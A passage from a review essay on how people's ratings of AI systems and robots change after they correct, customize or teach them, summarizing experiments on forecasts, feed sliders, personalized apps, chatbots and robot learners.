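|---|---|---|
| Only hard ones | 22% | 3.98 |
| A random mixture | 17% | 4.50 |
| Only easy ones | 11% | 4.87 |

The program didn't learn, and all the groups judged the same kind of mixture of pictures at the end, so the differences must come from what people saw during training. People who had seen only hard pictures also thought the program was more deceptive than people who had seen only easy ones did. A company could therefore raise its product's ratings without improving it by having people practice on easy cases.

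All 605 people supposedly trained the program, so the experiment doesn't show whether trainers rate a system differently from other people. But it does reveal a problem with comparing the two groups. An annotator who has spent a week on the hardest cases may well rate the system lower than a held-out rater who has seen only typical ones, even if ownership has raised the annotator's rating somewhat. Comparing the annotator with a yoked observer, who would see the same hard cases, would remove the difference in what they've seen.

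### Rating a model before the corrections take effect

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments, and giving feedback raised trust in one of them. Participants imagined that they had to sort their boss's email and were trying out a program that labeled each message as about hockey or baseball. They went through 20 messages. Some gave no feedback, some confirmed or corrected the program's labels, and some told it which three words it should use. Half of each group also saw the three words the program had relied on. Participants who gave feedback were told that the program would learn from it after the last message, and they rated the program before seeing any more of its labels.

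The first experiment used a weak model that mislabeled five of the 20 messages. People who gave either kind of feedback were less frustrated with it and trusted it more than people who gave none. But those who suggested words rated its ability to tell hockey from baseball lower than people who gave no feedback did.

These results are compatible because the two questions were about different things. Participants rated the model's ability as it stood, but their trust ratings were about letting it sort the boss's email, presumably after the update. A person who has just suggested better words can reasonably think that a model is poor now and will soon be good. Among those who suggested words, 76% expected the model to do better on new messages, compared with 59% of those who corrected labels and 47% of those who gave no feedback.

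Participants were right to expect the model to improve. When Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied the feedback, the model's average accuracy rose from 76.5% to 86.2% with the suggested words and to 83.6% with the corrected labels. The extra trust may therefore have been a reasonable prediction rather than an inflated rating.

The second experiment supports this reading. Its model got 18 of the 20 messages right, and feedback improved its accuracy by only about one percentage point. This time feedback did not generally raise trust. People who had to suggest words without seeing the program's own words trusted it less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanation, perhaps because they couldn't see what their suggestions were for.

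Nearly half of the people who gave the weak model no feedback still expected it to improve. One of them explained that "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms". The same assumption may have led participants in the text experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues to see progress where there was none. It can't fully explain the results, because people who watched the face detector thought it was getting worse.

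Showing people the program's words also had a strong effect. When explaining their answers, 81% of those who saw the weak model's words described the model as not good enough, compared with 26% of those who didn't see them. People who saw the strong model's words were more likely to call it good enough. Explanations can change ratings by themselves, and Honeycutt and colleagues displayed them only in the text experiments, which makes it hard to attribute the difference to subjectivity.

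### Musicians who trained their own systems

Participants in all these experiments spent less than half an hour with a system that had no personal importance to them and didn't change while they used it. Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011), in *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, observed people in the opposite situation. Seven composers, 21 students and a professional cellist used a program called the Wekinator to train models that turned their movements into sounds or recognized their gestures. They demonstrated a gesture, specified what the gesture should mean, tried the result, and added or replaced examples until they were satisfied.

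Their final ratings were very high. The students gave an average of 4.9 out of 5 to the statement that their classifiers were reliable. The cellist, who trained eight classifiers to recognize how she was moving her bow, gave six of them 10 out of 10 and the other two 9. Nobody else rated these systems, so the scores alone don't show how much bias raised them. The scores would probably have been high even without bias, because people tended to keep training until they liked the result, and they had trained the models on their own movements.

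The cellist's earlier ratings are more informative because she scored each version of a classifier as she worked. Fiebrink and colleagues later compared her scores with cross-validation accuracy for the six tasks where they could. This accuracy is measured by repeatedly training a model on some of the examples and testing it on the rest. In four tasks, she tended to give higher scores to versions with lower measured accuracy (correlations from −0.44 to −0.74), and in the other two the correlations were positive (0.65 and 0.93). Some of these correlations may be based on as few as three versions, the minimum for including a task in the analysis.

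Faults in the accuracy figures, rather than bias in her judgment, explain the four negative correlations. In one early set of examples, every instance of one bow position had the wrong label. A model could easily learn these labels and then score well on test examples with the same mistake. In other cases she had unknowingly changed something else along with the gesture, such as the string she was playing, and the model had probably learned to recognize that instead. Cross-validation couldn't detect these problems, but she noticed them when she played. An accuracy score is a fair standard for judging a trainer's rating only if it comes from correctly labeled examples that resemble the system's real use.

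The musicians also took some of the blame when a model failed. Several composers and students practiced the gestures that their models handled well, as they would practice an ordinary instrument. When one of the cellist's classifiers confused two bouncing bow strokes, she decided that her own technique wasn't distinct enough and worked on it, and both her playing and the classifier improved.

That was a sensible response, but the same habit could inflate a rating. If the office worker thinks her assistant misfiled a message because she had labeled similar messages inconsistently, she may not count the error against it, whereas her colleague, who labeled nothing, would. People correcting boxes around faces could not excuse the system this way, because they could see that the system was at fault.

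## Rating a system after customizing or controlling it

The people who corrected boxes around faces were repairing a system's mistakes. Other users adjust a system to get more of what they want, for example by moving a slider, changing a forecast or giving a chatbot a personality. They spend less time looking at errors, so whatever lowered the correctors' ratings should affect their ratings less. Some experiments find that this kind of control makes people more satisfied, though they may be more satisfied with the procedure than with the system. The most striking result in this literature was weaker when some of the same researchers tested it again.

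### Forecasts that people could adjust

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether letting people adjust an algorithm would make them more willing to use it. Participants estimated the percentile in which real high school seniors had scored on a standardized math test, based on nine facts about each student. A statistical model made estimates from the same facts. The researchers told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average and paid bonuses for accuracy.

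In the first study, with 288 people, most participants had to decide beforehand whether to use the model's forecasts or their own for 20 predictions. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

The second study, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

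| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Adjusting forecasts by up to 2 percentiles can only slightly reduce an average error of 17.5, yet almost as many people chose the algorithm with that limit as with a limit of 10. Participants with the 2-percentile limit moved the forecasts by an average of only 1.33 percentiles. People also prefer adjustable forecasts when the forecasts come from another person. In a supplementary study, the option to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share of people who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

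People made these choices before using the model, so they weren't rating something they had helped shape. In the first two studies, participants also estimated the model's accuracy and reported their confidence in it after finishing their forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues found no interesting differences between the groups on these questions. The option to adjust the model made people much more willing to use it, but apparently didn't improve their opinion of it.

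The third study, with 818 people, comes closer to measuring how people rate a system after using it. The researchers assigned about half the participants to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter to adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter to adjust them freely. After ten forecasts, and before learning how accurate the forecasts were, participants rated their satisfaction with the procedure and their confidence that it had performed well. Those who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, by a little over half a standard deviation according to the published test statistics. Their confidence was only 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

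Everyone worked with the same model, but the final forecasts differed because some participants changed them. Better results can't explain the extra satisfaction, since people who adjusted the forecasts freely made larger errors than people who couldn't adjust them at all. Personal fit can't explain it either, because a student's test score doesn't depend on the forecaster's taste. Still, the ratings may not be inflated, since the satisfaction question was about the procedure and people may like having a say. Control made little difference on the question about performance, which had a more definite answer.

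At the end of the third study, people who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts in the first round seemed to have a higher opinion of the model. They had more confidence in it relative to themselves, and rated its accuracy more favorably relative to their own. They were also more likely to choose the unadjusted model for the second round (30% versus 12%). Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that satisfaction with the procedure may have affected how people felt about the model. But people who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they got no feedback on their own judgment. They may have overrated their own forecasting rather than underrated the model, and the researchers acknowledge that this could have contributed to their choices.

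### Whether choosing creates an illusion of control

People might value a tiny adjustment because they overestimate what it can achieve. Psychologists have long thought that choosing makes people overestimate their chances, so that someone who picks her own lottery ticket feels more likely to win than someone who is handed one. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments on this idea, with 10,825 participants. Choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it really improved their chances, although the researchers had expected a robust effect. In the exceptions, some participants already believed that the supposedly identical options were different, and chose accordingly.

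This is evidence against the idea that clicking on a setting is enough to make people think a system works better. But AI products seldom present their settings as identical options. A slider labeled "popularity" gives users a reason to believe that its positions have different effects, and they may keep believing this even if the slider does nothing.

### Controls that do nothing

In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a social media feed with control settings, some of which worked and some of which acted randomly. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. According to a later paper by some of the same researchers, a nonfunctional slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When the feed didn't match their expectations, users often took responsibility, even if the control was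 random.

A random slider can't learn what a person likes, so personal fit can't explain why she prefers the feed. Her preference seems close to pure inflation, but the experiment didn't hold the outputs constant. As Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, the feed displayed ten posts at a time, and moving the slider brought up others. People without a slider saw only the first ten, so even a random slider was useful because it gave people more to read.

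Hsu and colleagues, including Vaccaro, removed this advantage by letting everyone scroll through as many posts as they liked. In their main experiment, 762 people from a panel designed to represent US adults each browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a working slider that filtered posts by number of likes, some had a placebo slider that showed random selections, and some had a button that only swapped the first two threads. The rest had no control and saw the posts in either chronological or random order.

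The largest difference in satisfaction between any two of these five groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, with a 96% probability that it was below 0.45. In a second analysis, 123 people browsing their own Twitter feeds were also about equally satisfied with and without a slider. The placebo slider's effect on the average user was therefore much smaller than the 2018 result suggested, and may have been zero.

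These averages include many people who ignored the controls. In the main experiment, only 28% of those with a placebo slider used it. According to the researchers' statistical model, using the slider raised the probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control were also more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues think expectations were responsible, because people who believe a slider will improve the feed are more likely to use it and then notice improvements. Other explanations fit the results less well. The swap button didn't raise satisfaction appreciably, which suggests that clicking alone isn't enough. Putting the posts in random order didn't raise it appreciably either. People who had a slider but didn't use it were no more satisfied than people who had none.

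The evidence for expectations is indirect, though. Participants chose whether to use the slider, and those who tried it may already have been more interested in the feed. The researchers adjusted for some differences between participants, including familiarity with social media, but they didn't measure expectations, because asking about them can change them. A minute with a slider is also a poor test of ownership bias. The experiment puts a limit on how much a control can add to a first impression, but someone who has spent months adjusting her feed has far more invested in it.

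A placebo control can only work if users can't easily tell what it does. Vaccaro and colleagues chose to study settings whose effects are hard to judge. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) built working controls for feeds on the social network Bluesky and had ten people compare three versions, each with more controls than the last. The participants' experience depended more on whether they could check and repair the results than on how many controls they had. Ten people are too few to measure a bias in ratings, and the settings did change the feeds. Still, the result suggests that people judge a control by its effects when they can see them. The office worker can check whether her assistant now files messages about baseball as personal, but she would find it much harder to check a setting meant to make replies "more thoughtful".

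### Expectations without any control

A person who customizes a system usually expects it to get better, and this expectation could raise her rating even if she feels no ownership. Kosch and colleagues call it a placebo effect when people evaluate a system more favorably because they expect more of it. According to *The Illusion of Performance* (2024), their main finding was that people who worked with a supposedly supportive interface that did nothing thought they had performed better and reported a lower workload.

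Hsu and colleagues describe similar results from studies in which researchers told people that an AI was adapting the difficulty of a game or of anagram puzzles. The players felt more immersed and the puzzle solvers thought they had done better, although there was no AI. This happened even when the researchers described the AI as unreliable, perhaps because people already thought highly of AI. Another study used a meter that supposedly detected the emotion in participants' writing. Its readings were random, but people judged it accurate.

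Effort and ownership can't explain these ratings. Studies of customization have trouble ruling out the same effect, because inviting people to customize a product also leads them to expect it to improve. People in the 2018 feed study even came up with explanations for posts that didn't match the slider's setting.

Tracking ratings over time might help separate the two explanations. Expectations can be disappointed, and Hsu and colleagues warn that they can deteriorate quickly, possibly until distrust of a setting makes the experience worse. Feelings of ownership could instead grow as a person puts more of herself into a system. If so, a rating that rises just after customization and falls back within weeks would suggest expectations, while one that stays high although the outputs are no better would suggest ownership. The feed experiments can't distinguish the two because participants gave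 their ratings within minutes.

### Apps built around the user

Users can customize a generative AI system by giving it information about themselves or by asking it to revise what it has made. Most products combine the two. In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) separated them in an experiment with 300 people who wanted to walk more, eat better or spend less time looking at screens. For 240 of them, a language model built a small app to help with their goal. The other 60 received a fixed app that resembled an ordinary health tracker.

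Everyone who used the software answered three questions about their motivations and interests, but only half of the generated apps used the answers, so the people with personalized apps had done the same preparatory work as the others. Independently of this, half of the people with generated apps could request up to three revisions in their own words. The table gives the average ratings of the four groups with generated apps.

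| App | Feeling of ownership (1 to 5) | Match with how they see themselves (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither personalized nor open to revision | 2.88 | 4.45 |
| Open to revision | 2.80 | 4.25 |
| Personalized | 3.49 | 5.10 |
| Personalized and open to revision | 3.16 | 4.24 |

Personalization without revision raised feelings of ownership by 0.42 standard deviations over the basic generated app (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.77). Participants in this condition also reported the highest satisfaction of the four groups, at 4.90 out of 7. But these comparisons were exploratory. The researchers compared three groups with the basic one on eleven outcomes, and chance alone would produce one or two significant results among 33 comparisons. None of the outcomes they had specified in advance differed reliably.

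Each participant received a different app, so the outputs weren't constant. A personalized app may have suited people better, and that fit alone could explain both their feeling that the app was theirs and their higher satisfaction. Researchers studying ownership bias usually treat the feeling of ownership as a possible cause of higher ratings, but here both may haveresulted from better fit.

Being able to revise the app didn't increase people's feeling of ownership, whether or not the app was personalized. Ahmed and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that effort makes people value a thing more. They note that people who could revise a personalized app found the process the most mentally demanding, and they describe this group's feeling of ownership as among the lowest. That description is inconsistent with their data, in which the group's average ownership score of 3.16 is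 the second highest of the four groups.

Participants' effort also had little chance of producing lasting improvements, because each request made the model rebuild the whole app from the original plan without looking at the current version or earlier requests. A second revision could easily undo the first. One participant liked the second version best but ended up with a later one. Having a revision overwritten may be much like taking apart a finished Lego set. A tool that edited the existing app would have allowed a fairer test of the effect of effort.

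People who asked for more revisions gave lower ratings. Average satisfaction was 5.00 after one revision, 4.81 after two and 3.72 after three, and the feeling of ownership fell from 3.49 to 3.08 to 2.57. But participants chose how many revisions to request, and those who disliked their first app had the most reason to continue. Ahmed and colleagues favor this explanation, partly because people who revised more didn't report less choice or a weaker sense of agency. Companies that study their own usage records might likewise find that the customers who customize most are the least satisfied, even if customizing made each of them happier than before.

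People who received the fixed app spent a median of 8.4 minutes on the study, compared with 32.4 minutes for those who had a personalized app they could revise. If involvement strongly inflated ratings, the people who helped create their apps should have been more satisfied, but they weren't. No group with a generated app did reliably better than the fixed-app group on any outcome specified in advance. However, the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about half a standard deviation. The generated apps may also have been worse, with some inflation in the ratings making up for this.

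### Chatbots that people call their own

People who customize a chatbot often spend much longer on it than the participants in these experiments did. In *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) asked 169 people in the US and UK about their experience customizing services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.ai. These users had written standing instructions or created their own characters. Their reasons included wanting more reliable answers, emotional support, or an assistant that would disagree with them. Some wanted the AI to be an extension of themselves. Many felt customizing gave them more support, autonomy and ownership. The researchers warn that this may partly be "pseudo-autonomy", a sense of personal control over a system whose limits the company sets.

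These answers are good evidence of how customizers feel, but not of inflated ratings. All 169 people had customized an AI, so there was no comparison group, and people who already like chatbots are probably more likely to customize one. Some questions also invited favorable answers. One asked what was best about being able to customize an AI, and none of the published questions asked what was worst. Each person was also describing a different assistant, so the outputs weren't held constant.

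An experiment by Song and colleagues (2024) is more informative about the effect of customizing. As Skjuve and colleagues summarize it, people who had customized an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving when it failed. Similarly, the musicians practiced harder when their models failed, and the feed users took responsibility for a random slider. A study could test whether such forgiveness inflates ratings by asking customizers how many errors they saw as well as how good the system was. If they counted as many errors as other people but still rated the system higher, forgiveness would explain the higher ratings better than inattention.

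Skjuve and colleagues also cite Hannig and colleagues (2025), who linked customization to greater trust and less concern about made-up answers and privacy. Whether these changes in attitude are mistaken depends on what people customized. An instruction to admit uncertainty might reduce made-up answers, but a friendlier tone would not, and neither would do much for privacy. If trust rose after a change of tone, that would be a clearer sign of bias than most of the findings on satisfaction.

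Much of the research on ownership and AI is about what people make with AI. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one task they had done with AI that felt like their own work and one that didn't. They received 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users recruited through the researchers' own networks and university mailing lists. Respondents felt that work was theirs when they had led the process, made the decisions or rewritten the result, but not when they had only approved what the AI suggested.

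People can feel strong ownership of the work even if they rate the assistant poorly. One respondent felt more ownership "because AI failed so horribly", since its bad attempt had helped clarify what they wanted.

People may also feel ownership of a text for different reasons than they feel ownership of a system. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Draxler and colleagues found that people felt more ownership of AI-generated text when they had more influence over it, but not when it was only personalized. In the experiment with apps, personalization seemed to matter and the chance to make revisions didn't. The studies differ in too many ways to establish why their results differ, but authorship probably matters to people who put their names on a text, while app users may care more about whether the app was made for them.

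A few of the people surveyed by Wei and colleagues had adapted a model to themselves with instructions and samples of their work, and now thought of it as "their AI". Wei and colleagues ask whether such setups are really unique, and how people would feel if they learned that theirs was much like everyone else's. A useful experiment would test whether learning this also changes ratings. Telling users that other people's instructions are nearly identical would not change the assistant's answers or how well they fit the user. If users then rated the assistant lower, part of their earlier rating would have come from the belief that nobody else had one like it.

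## Rating a robot or agent after teaching it

Someone who teaches a robot watches it make mistakes, responds, and sees whether it improves. Teaching therefore lets people see progress they can attribute to their own work, which moving a slider does not. Two experiments have compared people who taught with people who did not. In one, teaching made people trust a robot more, and in the other it made no detectable difference.

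### Teachers and supervisors of a virtual robot

In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) had people train a virtual robot to follow social norms in a healthcare setting. They randomly assigned each participant either to teach the robot interactively or to supervise it. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making frequent mistakes to performing almost flawlessly. Participants reported their trust in the robot throughout the training, and how much of its improvement they attributed to their own contributions.

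Teachers lost less trust in the robot than supervisors did when it made early mistakes. They also trusted it more to perform well on additional tasks and took more credit for its progress. These differences appeared even when the robot learned slowly.

The experimenters controlled the robot's behavior, so its progress did not depend on how well anyone taught it. Personal fit can't explain the teachers' higher trust, because the robot never adapted to them. The supervisors served much the same purpose as yoked observers, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of the teachers' belief that they had taught the robot and the work they put into teaching it.

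This result is the reverse of the one from the 2020 face-detection experiment, in which people who corrected a system trusted it less. A supervisor can only count an early mistake against the robot, but a teacher may expect it from a beginner and use it to decide what to teach next. People drawing boxes around faces in the 2020 experiment also had to wait until the end of a round for any change.

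The teachers were wrong to take credit for the robot's improvement, since it would have improved whatever they did. But they had good reason to believe they had helped, because the experimenters had presented the robot as a learner and it got better during the teaching. Users of real systems can make the same mistake when they are correcting a product while the company improves it in the background.

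### Whether the teachers expected too much

Teachers and supervisors saw a robot improve to nearly the same flawless standard but expected different things of it on additional tasks, so at least one group's expectations must have been wrong on average. Supervisors may have been too pessimistic if they still held the robot's early mistakes against it after it stopped making them. The teachers' extra trust would still count as inflation, because their involvement produced it, but an inflated rating can be more accurate than one without inflation.

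A teacher also knows things that could justify higher expectations. If the office worker has taught her assistant that messages about baseball are personal, she can reasonably expect it to treat messages about basketball as personal too. She may also assume she will be there to correct it if it doesn't. A supervisor has less reason to expect the assistant to generalize this way or to assume he will be there to correct it.

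The credit that teachers took complicates this defense. If an assistant's accuracy rises from 50% to 95%, someone who thinks it is simply a fast learner should expect it to pick up new tasks quickly, whoever teaches it, while someone who thinks her own teaching made the difference should expect less of it on tasks she hasn't taught. Chi and Malle's teachers took more of the credit and still expected more of the robot. These beliefs are consistent if the teachers thought their lessons would carry over or expected to keep teaching. Otherwise, they were probably just well disposed toward a robot they saw as their pupil.

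Researchers can't use a scripted robot to test whether teachers' extra trust is justified, because the script determines how the robot performs on further tasks. A better test would use a robot that learns. Researchers could pay teachers and observers for accurate predictions of how it will do on new tasks, then let it attempt them without further help. If the teachers' predictions were too high and the observers' were about right, the teachers' extra trust would be an error.

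### Teaching a robot to recognize shapes

An experiment at Bielefeld University in Germany varied how deeply 143 adults took part in training a NAO, a small humanoid robot, to tell circles, squares and triangles apart. In each round, the robot chose one of two shapes to match a given name, pointed at it and announced its choice. The trainer then marked the choice right or wrong. Unlike the virtual robot, the NAO actually learned from this feedback, and it mastered the task in about 15 rounds.

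The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. The table shows their average ratings on seven-point scales. "Trust in competence" covers the robot's reliability and ability, and "emotional trust" covers qualities such as warmth and good intentions.

| Group | Self-investment | Ownership | Trust in competence | Emotional trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained the robot (35 people) | 3.10 | 1.55 | 4.06 | 4.44 |
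| Watched the experimenter train it (33) | 2.06 | 1.51 | 3.95 | 4.39 |
| Only heard about its training (38) | 1.53 | 1.50 | 4.02 | 4.11 |
| Heard nothing about its training (37) | 1.57 | 1.50 | 4.24 | 4.57 |

Teaching made people feel that they had invested more of themselves in the robot (F(3,139) = 12.20, p < 0.001), although even the teachers' average was below the midpoint of the scale. It did not make them feel that the robot was theirs, as the four groups' average ownership ratings differed by only 0.05 points (F(3,139) = 0.08). Neither kind of trust differed significantly between the groups (F(3,139) = 0.71 and 1.17).

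The people who had heard nothing about the training gave the highest average ratings for both kinds of trust. They had only seen the robot introduce itself and make some simple movements, so they had not yet seen it make a mistake. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and they don't suggest that teaching inflates trust.

Everyone then played a card game with the robot. Participants used two rules, one for shapes and one for colors, to work out the missing cards in a sequence. They had seen the rules for only 30 seconds. After each of their answers, the robot gave its own, and participants could change theirs. The researchers had secretly given the robot a different color rule, so some of its suggestions were wrong. The robot followed the same script with every group.

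The teachers showed no sign of excusing the robot's errors out of loyalty. Their average confidence in its color suggestions was 3.93, the lowest of the four groups, compared with 4.42 among people who had heard nothing about its training. Their confidence in its shape suggestions, which drew on what they had taught it, was 5.61, in the middle of the range. None of these differences was significant.

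People who felt more ownership trusted the robot more. Ownership accounted for about 11% of the variation in trust in its competence and 6% in emotional trust. But teaching had not produced the feeling of ownership, and people with more experience of robots tended to report more of it, so the correlation may only mean that some people like robots more than others. Ownership ratings averaged about 1.5 out of 7, so most participants felt hardly any. The experiment is good evidence that a few minutes of teaching need not create a sense of ownership, but it can't show how a strong one would affect ratings.

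The researchers suggest that the teachers felt so little ownership because they had no real decisions to make. They had to teach the robot the correct answer, and the correct answer for a circle is the same whoever does the teaching. They rated their control over the robot at only 2.56 out of 7. The teachers also spent little time with the robot, and it had nothing to do with their own goals or values.

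### Why the two experiments may disagree

Chance could account for some of the disagreement. The Bielefeld researchers calculated that they needed 144 participants to reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation. That is about right for two groups of 72, but they divided their participants among four groups, so a comparison between the teachers and the people who watched the training had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a difference of that size. The teachers' trust in the robot's competence was 0.11 points higher than that of the people who watched, but based on the published averages and standard deviations, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5 points.

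Comparing the teachers with the other three groups combined gives a more precise estimate. Average trust was practically identical, and the true difference is probably no more than about a third of a point in either direction. A large effect is therefore unlikely in that setting, but teaching could have raised trust by two or three tenths of a point without the experiment detecting it.

The comparison groups also differed. In Bielefeld, observers watched the experimenter train the robot, and they may have assumed that an expert had trained it well. If so, their trust in the experimenter could have hidden a bias among people who trained the robot themselves. Researchers could avoid this by having observers watch another participant.

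Timing may have mattered too. Chi and Malle measured trust while their robot was still making mistakes, when teachers and supervisors had the most reason to react differently. The Bielefeld questionnaire came after the robot had mastered its task. If teaching mainly softens the impact of early mistakes, a questionnaire at the end would miss much of the effect. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because Chi and Malle's teachers also had higher expectations for additional tasks.

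Both robots improved in front of their teachers, so both experiments met the completion condition that Norton and colleagues proposed for the IKEA effect. The improvement was probably more impressive in the robot that learned how to behave around patients, because that task looks much harder than choosing between two shapes. A robot that picks one of two shapes at random is already right half the time, and few people would be surprised that it can learn the rest. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) suggests that showing teachers what a robot has learned may raise their trust by making the robot more transparent and predictable. This effect doesn't require a feeling of ownership, and it should also occur in observers if they see the same progress.

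The kind of task also affects how much credit a teacher can take. People disagree about norms, so a teacher can see a well-behaved robot as a reflection of her own judgment. She then has a motive to speak well of it, because criticizing it would mean criticizing her teaching. Someone who has told a robot which shape is a triangle has no such motive. This explanation fits the low ratings for control in Bielefeld, but it rests on a comparison between experiments that differed in many other ways. A direct test would use one robot and one task, such as arranging objects on a shelf, and have some teachers follow a given plan while others decide where everything goes.

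### Robots that forget what people taught them

Chi and Malle's robot always ended up performing well, even when it learned slowly, but real robots often don't. In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023), 60 people each taught a robot 25 household objects over five sessions. In each session, a participant showed the robot five objects and named them, then asked it to find and point to objects on a table. Participants chose which objects to test, including ones from earlier sessions.

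The robot used one of three learning methods. The simplest trained it only on the latest objects, which made it forget earlier ones, a common problem called catastrophic forgetting. A more advanced method stored a separate summary of each kind of object to limit forgetting. The third kept all the old images and retrained the robot on everything. When the robot forgot, people's ratings of its trustworthiness, competence and usability fell over the sessions. But they did not find it very trustworthy or competent with any of the methods.

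A shorter paper by the same group, *Human Perceptions of Task Load and Trust when Interactively Teaching a Continual Learning Robot*, gives figures for 40 people, who were probably among the 60. Half taught the forgetful robot and half the one with the more advanced method.

| Robot | Accuracy at first | Accuracy later | Average trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | about 50% | about 27% | 1.87 |
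| More advanced | about 50% | about 50% | 2.83 |

The gap in trust is about 1.2 standard deviations, far larger than any effect of involvement in the experiments on correcting systems. The published significance test seems to treat each person's five ratings as coming from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is, but a gap this large would be significant even with one rating per person. Trust in the forgetful robot fell after the first session, while trust in the other robot showed no significant change.

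Everyone in these studies taught the robot, so the studies can't show whether teachers rated it higher than other people would have. They do show that teaching a robot for five sessions doesn't stop people from noticing that it performs badly. According to Ayub and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Chi and Malle suggested that trust could grow over time when people helped with the teaching, but its simulated robot followed a program and did not learn from them. Teachers have more reason to be patient with a robot whose mistakes reliably disappear than with one that forgets what it was taught.

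Under dissonance theory, people should inflate their ratings of a disappointing robot, such as a forgetful one, only if teaching it was hard work. Participants rated the workload at 28 out of 100 for the forgetful robot and 26 for the other, so again they had little effort to justify.

Forgetting also undoes the teacher's work, which might lower her rating by itself. In these experiments, accuracy fell at the same time, so either could have lowered trust. To separate them, researchers could have a robot forget the objects one participant taught it while learning the same number from someone else.

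Chi and Malle have since put more weight on performance in their 2025 Brown University paper, *Teaching methods shape expectations, but performance determines human trust in robot learners*. If the claim in the title holds generally, teachers' higher expectations should matter most before they have seen what a robot can do. Showing raters many outputs would then leave less room for the bias than asking for a first impression.

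### Credit for success and blame for failure

People's opinion of their own teaching also depends on how quickly the robot learns. In a laboratory experiment, 24 people taught simulated robots to put objects in suitable places. The robots varied in initial skill and learning speed. Slow learners frustrated participants. They thought the fast learners were more intelligent and likable, and felt more capable as teachers after working with them, whatever the robots' initial skill.

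They also gave up sooner on robots that started out with little skill, even those that learned quickly. In ordinary use, the people still teaching after a month would therefore mostly be those whose assistants had started well, which could make teachers' ratings look inflated when they are not.

Some people partly blame themselves when a robot they taught fails. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task* (2016) describes interviews with 11 people who had taught a robot to dance the Hokey Pokey. Nine thought they had been good teachers, but four put the robot's failures down partly to their own errors, such as skipping a move or not demonstrating it clearly.

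When teachers blame themselves for a robot's failures, this can keep its rating from falling, as may have happened with the Wekinator musicians' models. Taking credit for its successes should lower the rating, since the robot then gets less of the credit. A person who did both might give much the same rating as someone who did neither. Researchers should therefore ask separately how good the robot is, how much of its success is due to the teacher, and how much of its failure is due to the teacher.

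The dance lessons also suggest how a robot can raise expectations without learning anything. The robot responded aloud after each demonstrated move, and five of the 11 people said this made them think it understood, until it started making mistakes. Many chat assistants acknowledge corrections in a similar way, which may convince users that their feedback has worked before they have seen any evidence of it.

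### Robots that people assembled themselves

People who assemble a robot put work into it without influencing what it learns, so studying assembly helps separate the effect of making a robot from the effect of teaching it. Sun and Sundar (2016) found that people who set up a robot themselves tended to rate both the robot and the interaction more favorably, according to *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?* (Tsumura and Yamada, 2023).

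Sun and Sundar's analysis linked the higher ratings to a sense of ownership and accomplishment. People who found the robot more burdensome to set up rated it lower. If they had been justifying their effort, a more burdensome setup should have raised their ratings. As in the bracelet experiment, these links are weaker evidence than the effect of assembly itself.

Tsumura and Yamada had pairs of people build robots from Lego Mindstorms, a kit with motors and sensors. Some pairs built one robot together, and in others each person built their own. Building increased people's empathy for the robot, and sharing the work made no difference. This agrees with the finding from Bristol and Pune that children who built a toy together still came to value it more. Empathy between the two participants did not change significantly.

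People in both arrangements built a robot, so comparing them can't separate the effect of building the robot from the effect of spending time with it. Empathy is also different from a judgment of quality, since a person can feel sorry for a robot because it is clumsy. Empathy might still make her rate the robot more forgivingly, although Tsumura and Yamada report that in one of their earlier experiments, people's empathy for an agent fell when it made mistakes.

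Assembling a robot may also not make people trust it more, even if they rate it higher. Tsumura and Yamada describe an experiment by Wald and colleagues in which customizing a chatbot had no direct effect on how much people trusted it. A person may like a robot more for having built it and still not rely on it for anything important, just as people in the portfolio experiment became attached to their own portfolios without expecting them to earn more.

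### Teaching by choosing between options

The way people teach a robot may affect how they see it as much as whether they teach it at all. Tarakli and Di Nuovo compared several teaching methods in a study of 138 people. When people taught the robot by judging its actions, they found it more responsive and easier to use than in the conditions without interaction. When they taught it by expressing preferences between options, the results were similar to those in a passive "download" condition. Tarakli and Di Nuovo had not expected this, and suggest that preference teaching may not involve enough interaction and guidance to change how people see a robot.

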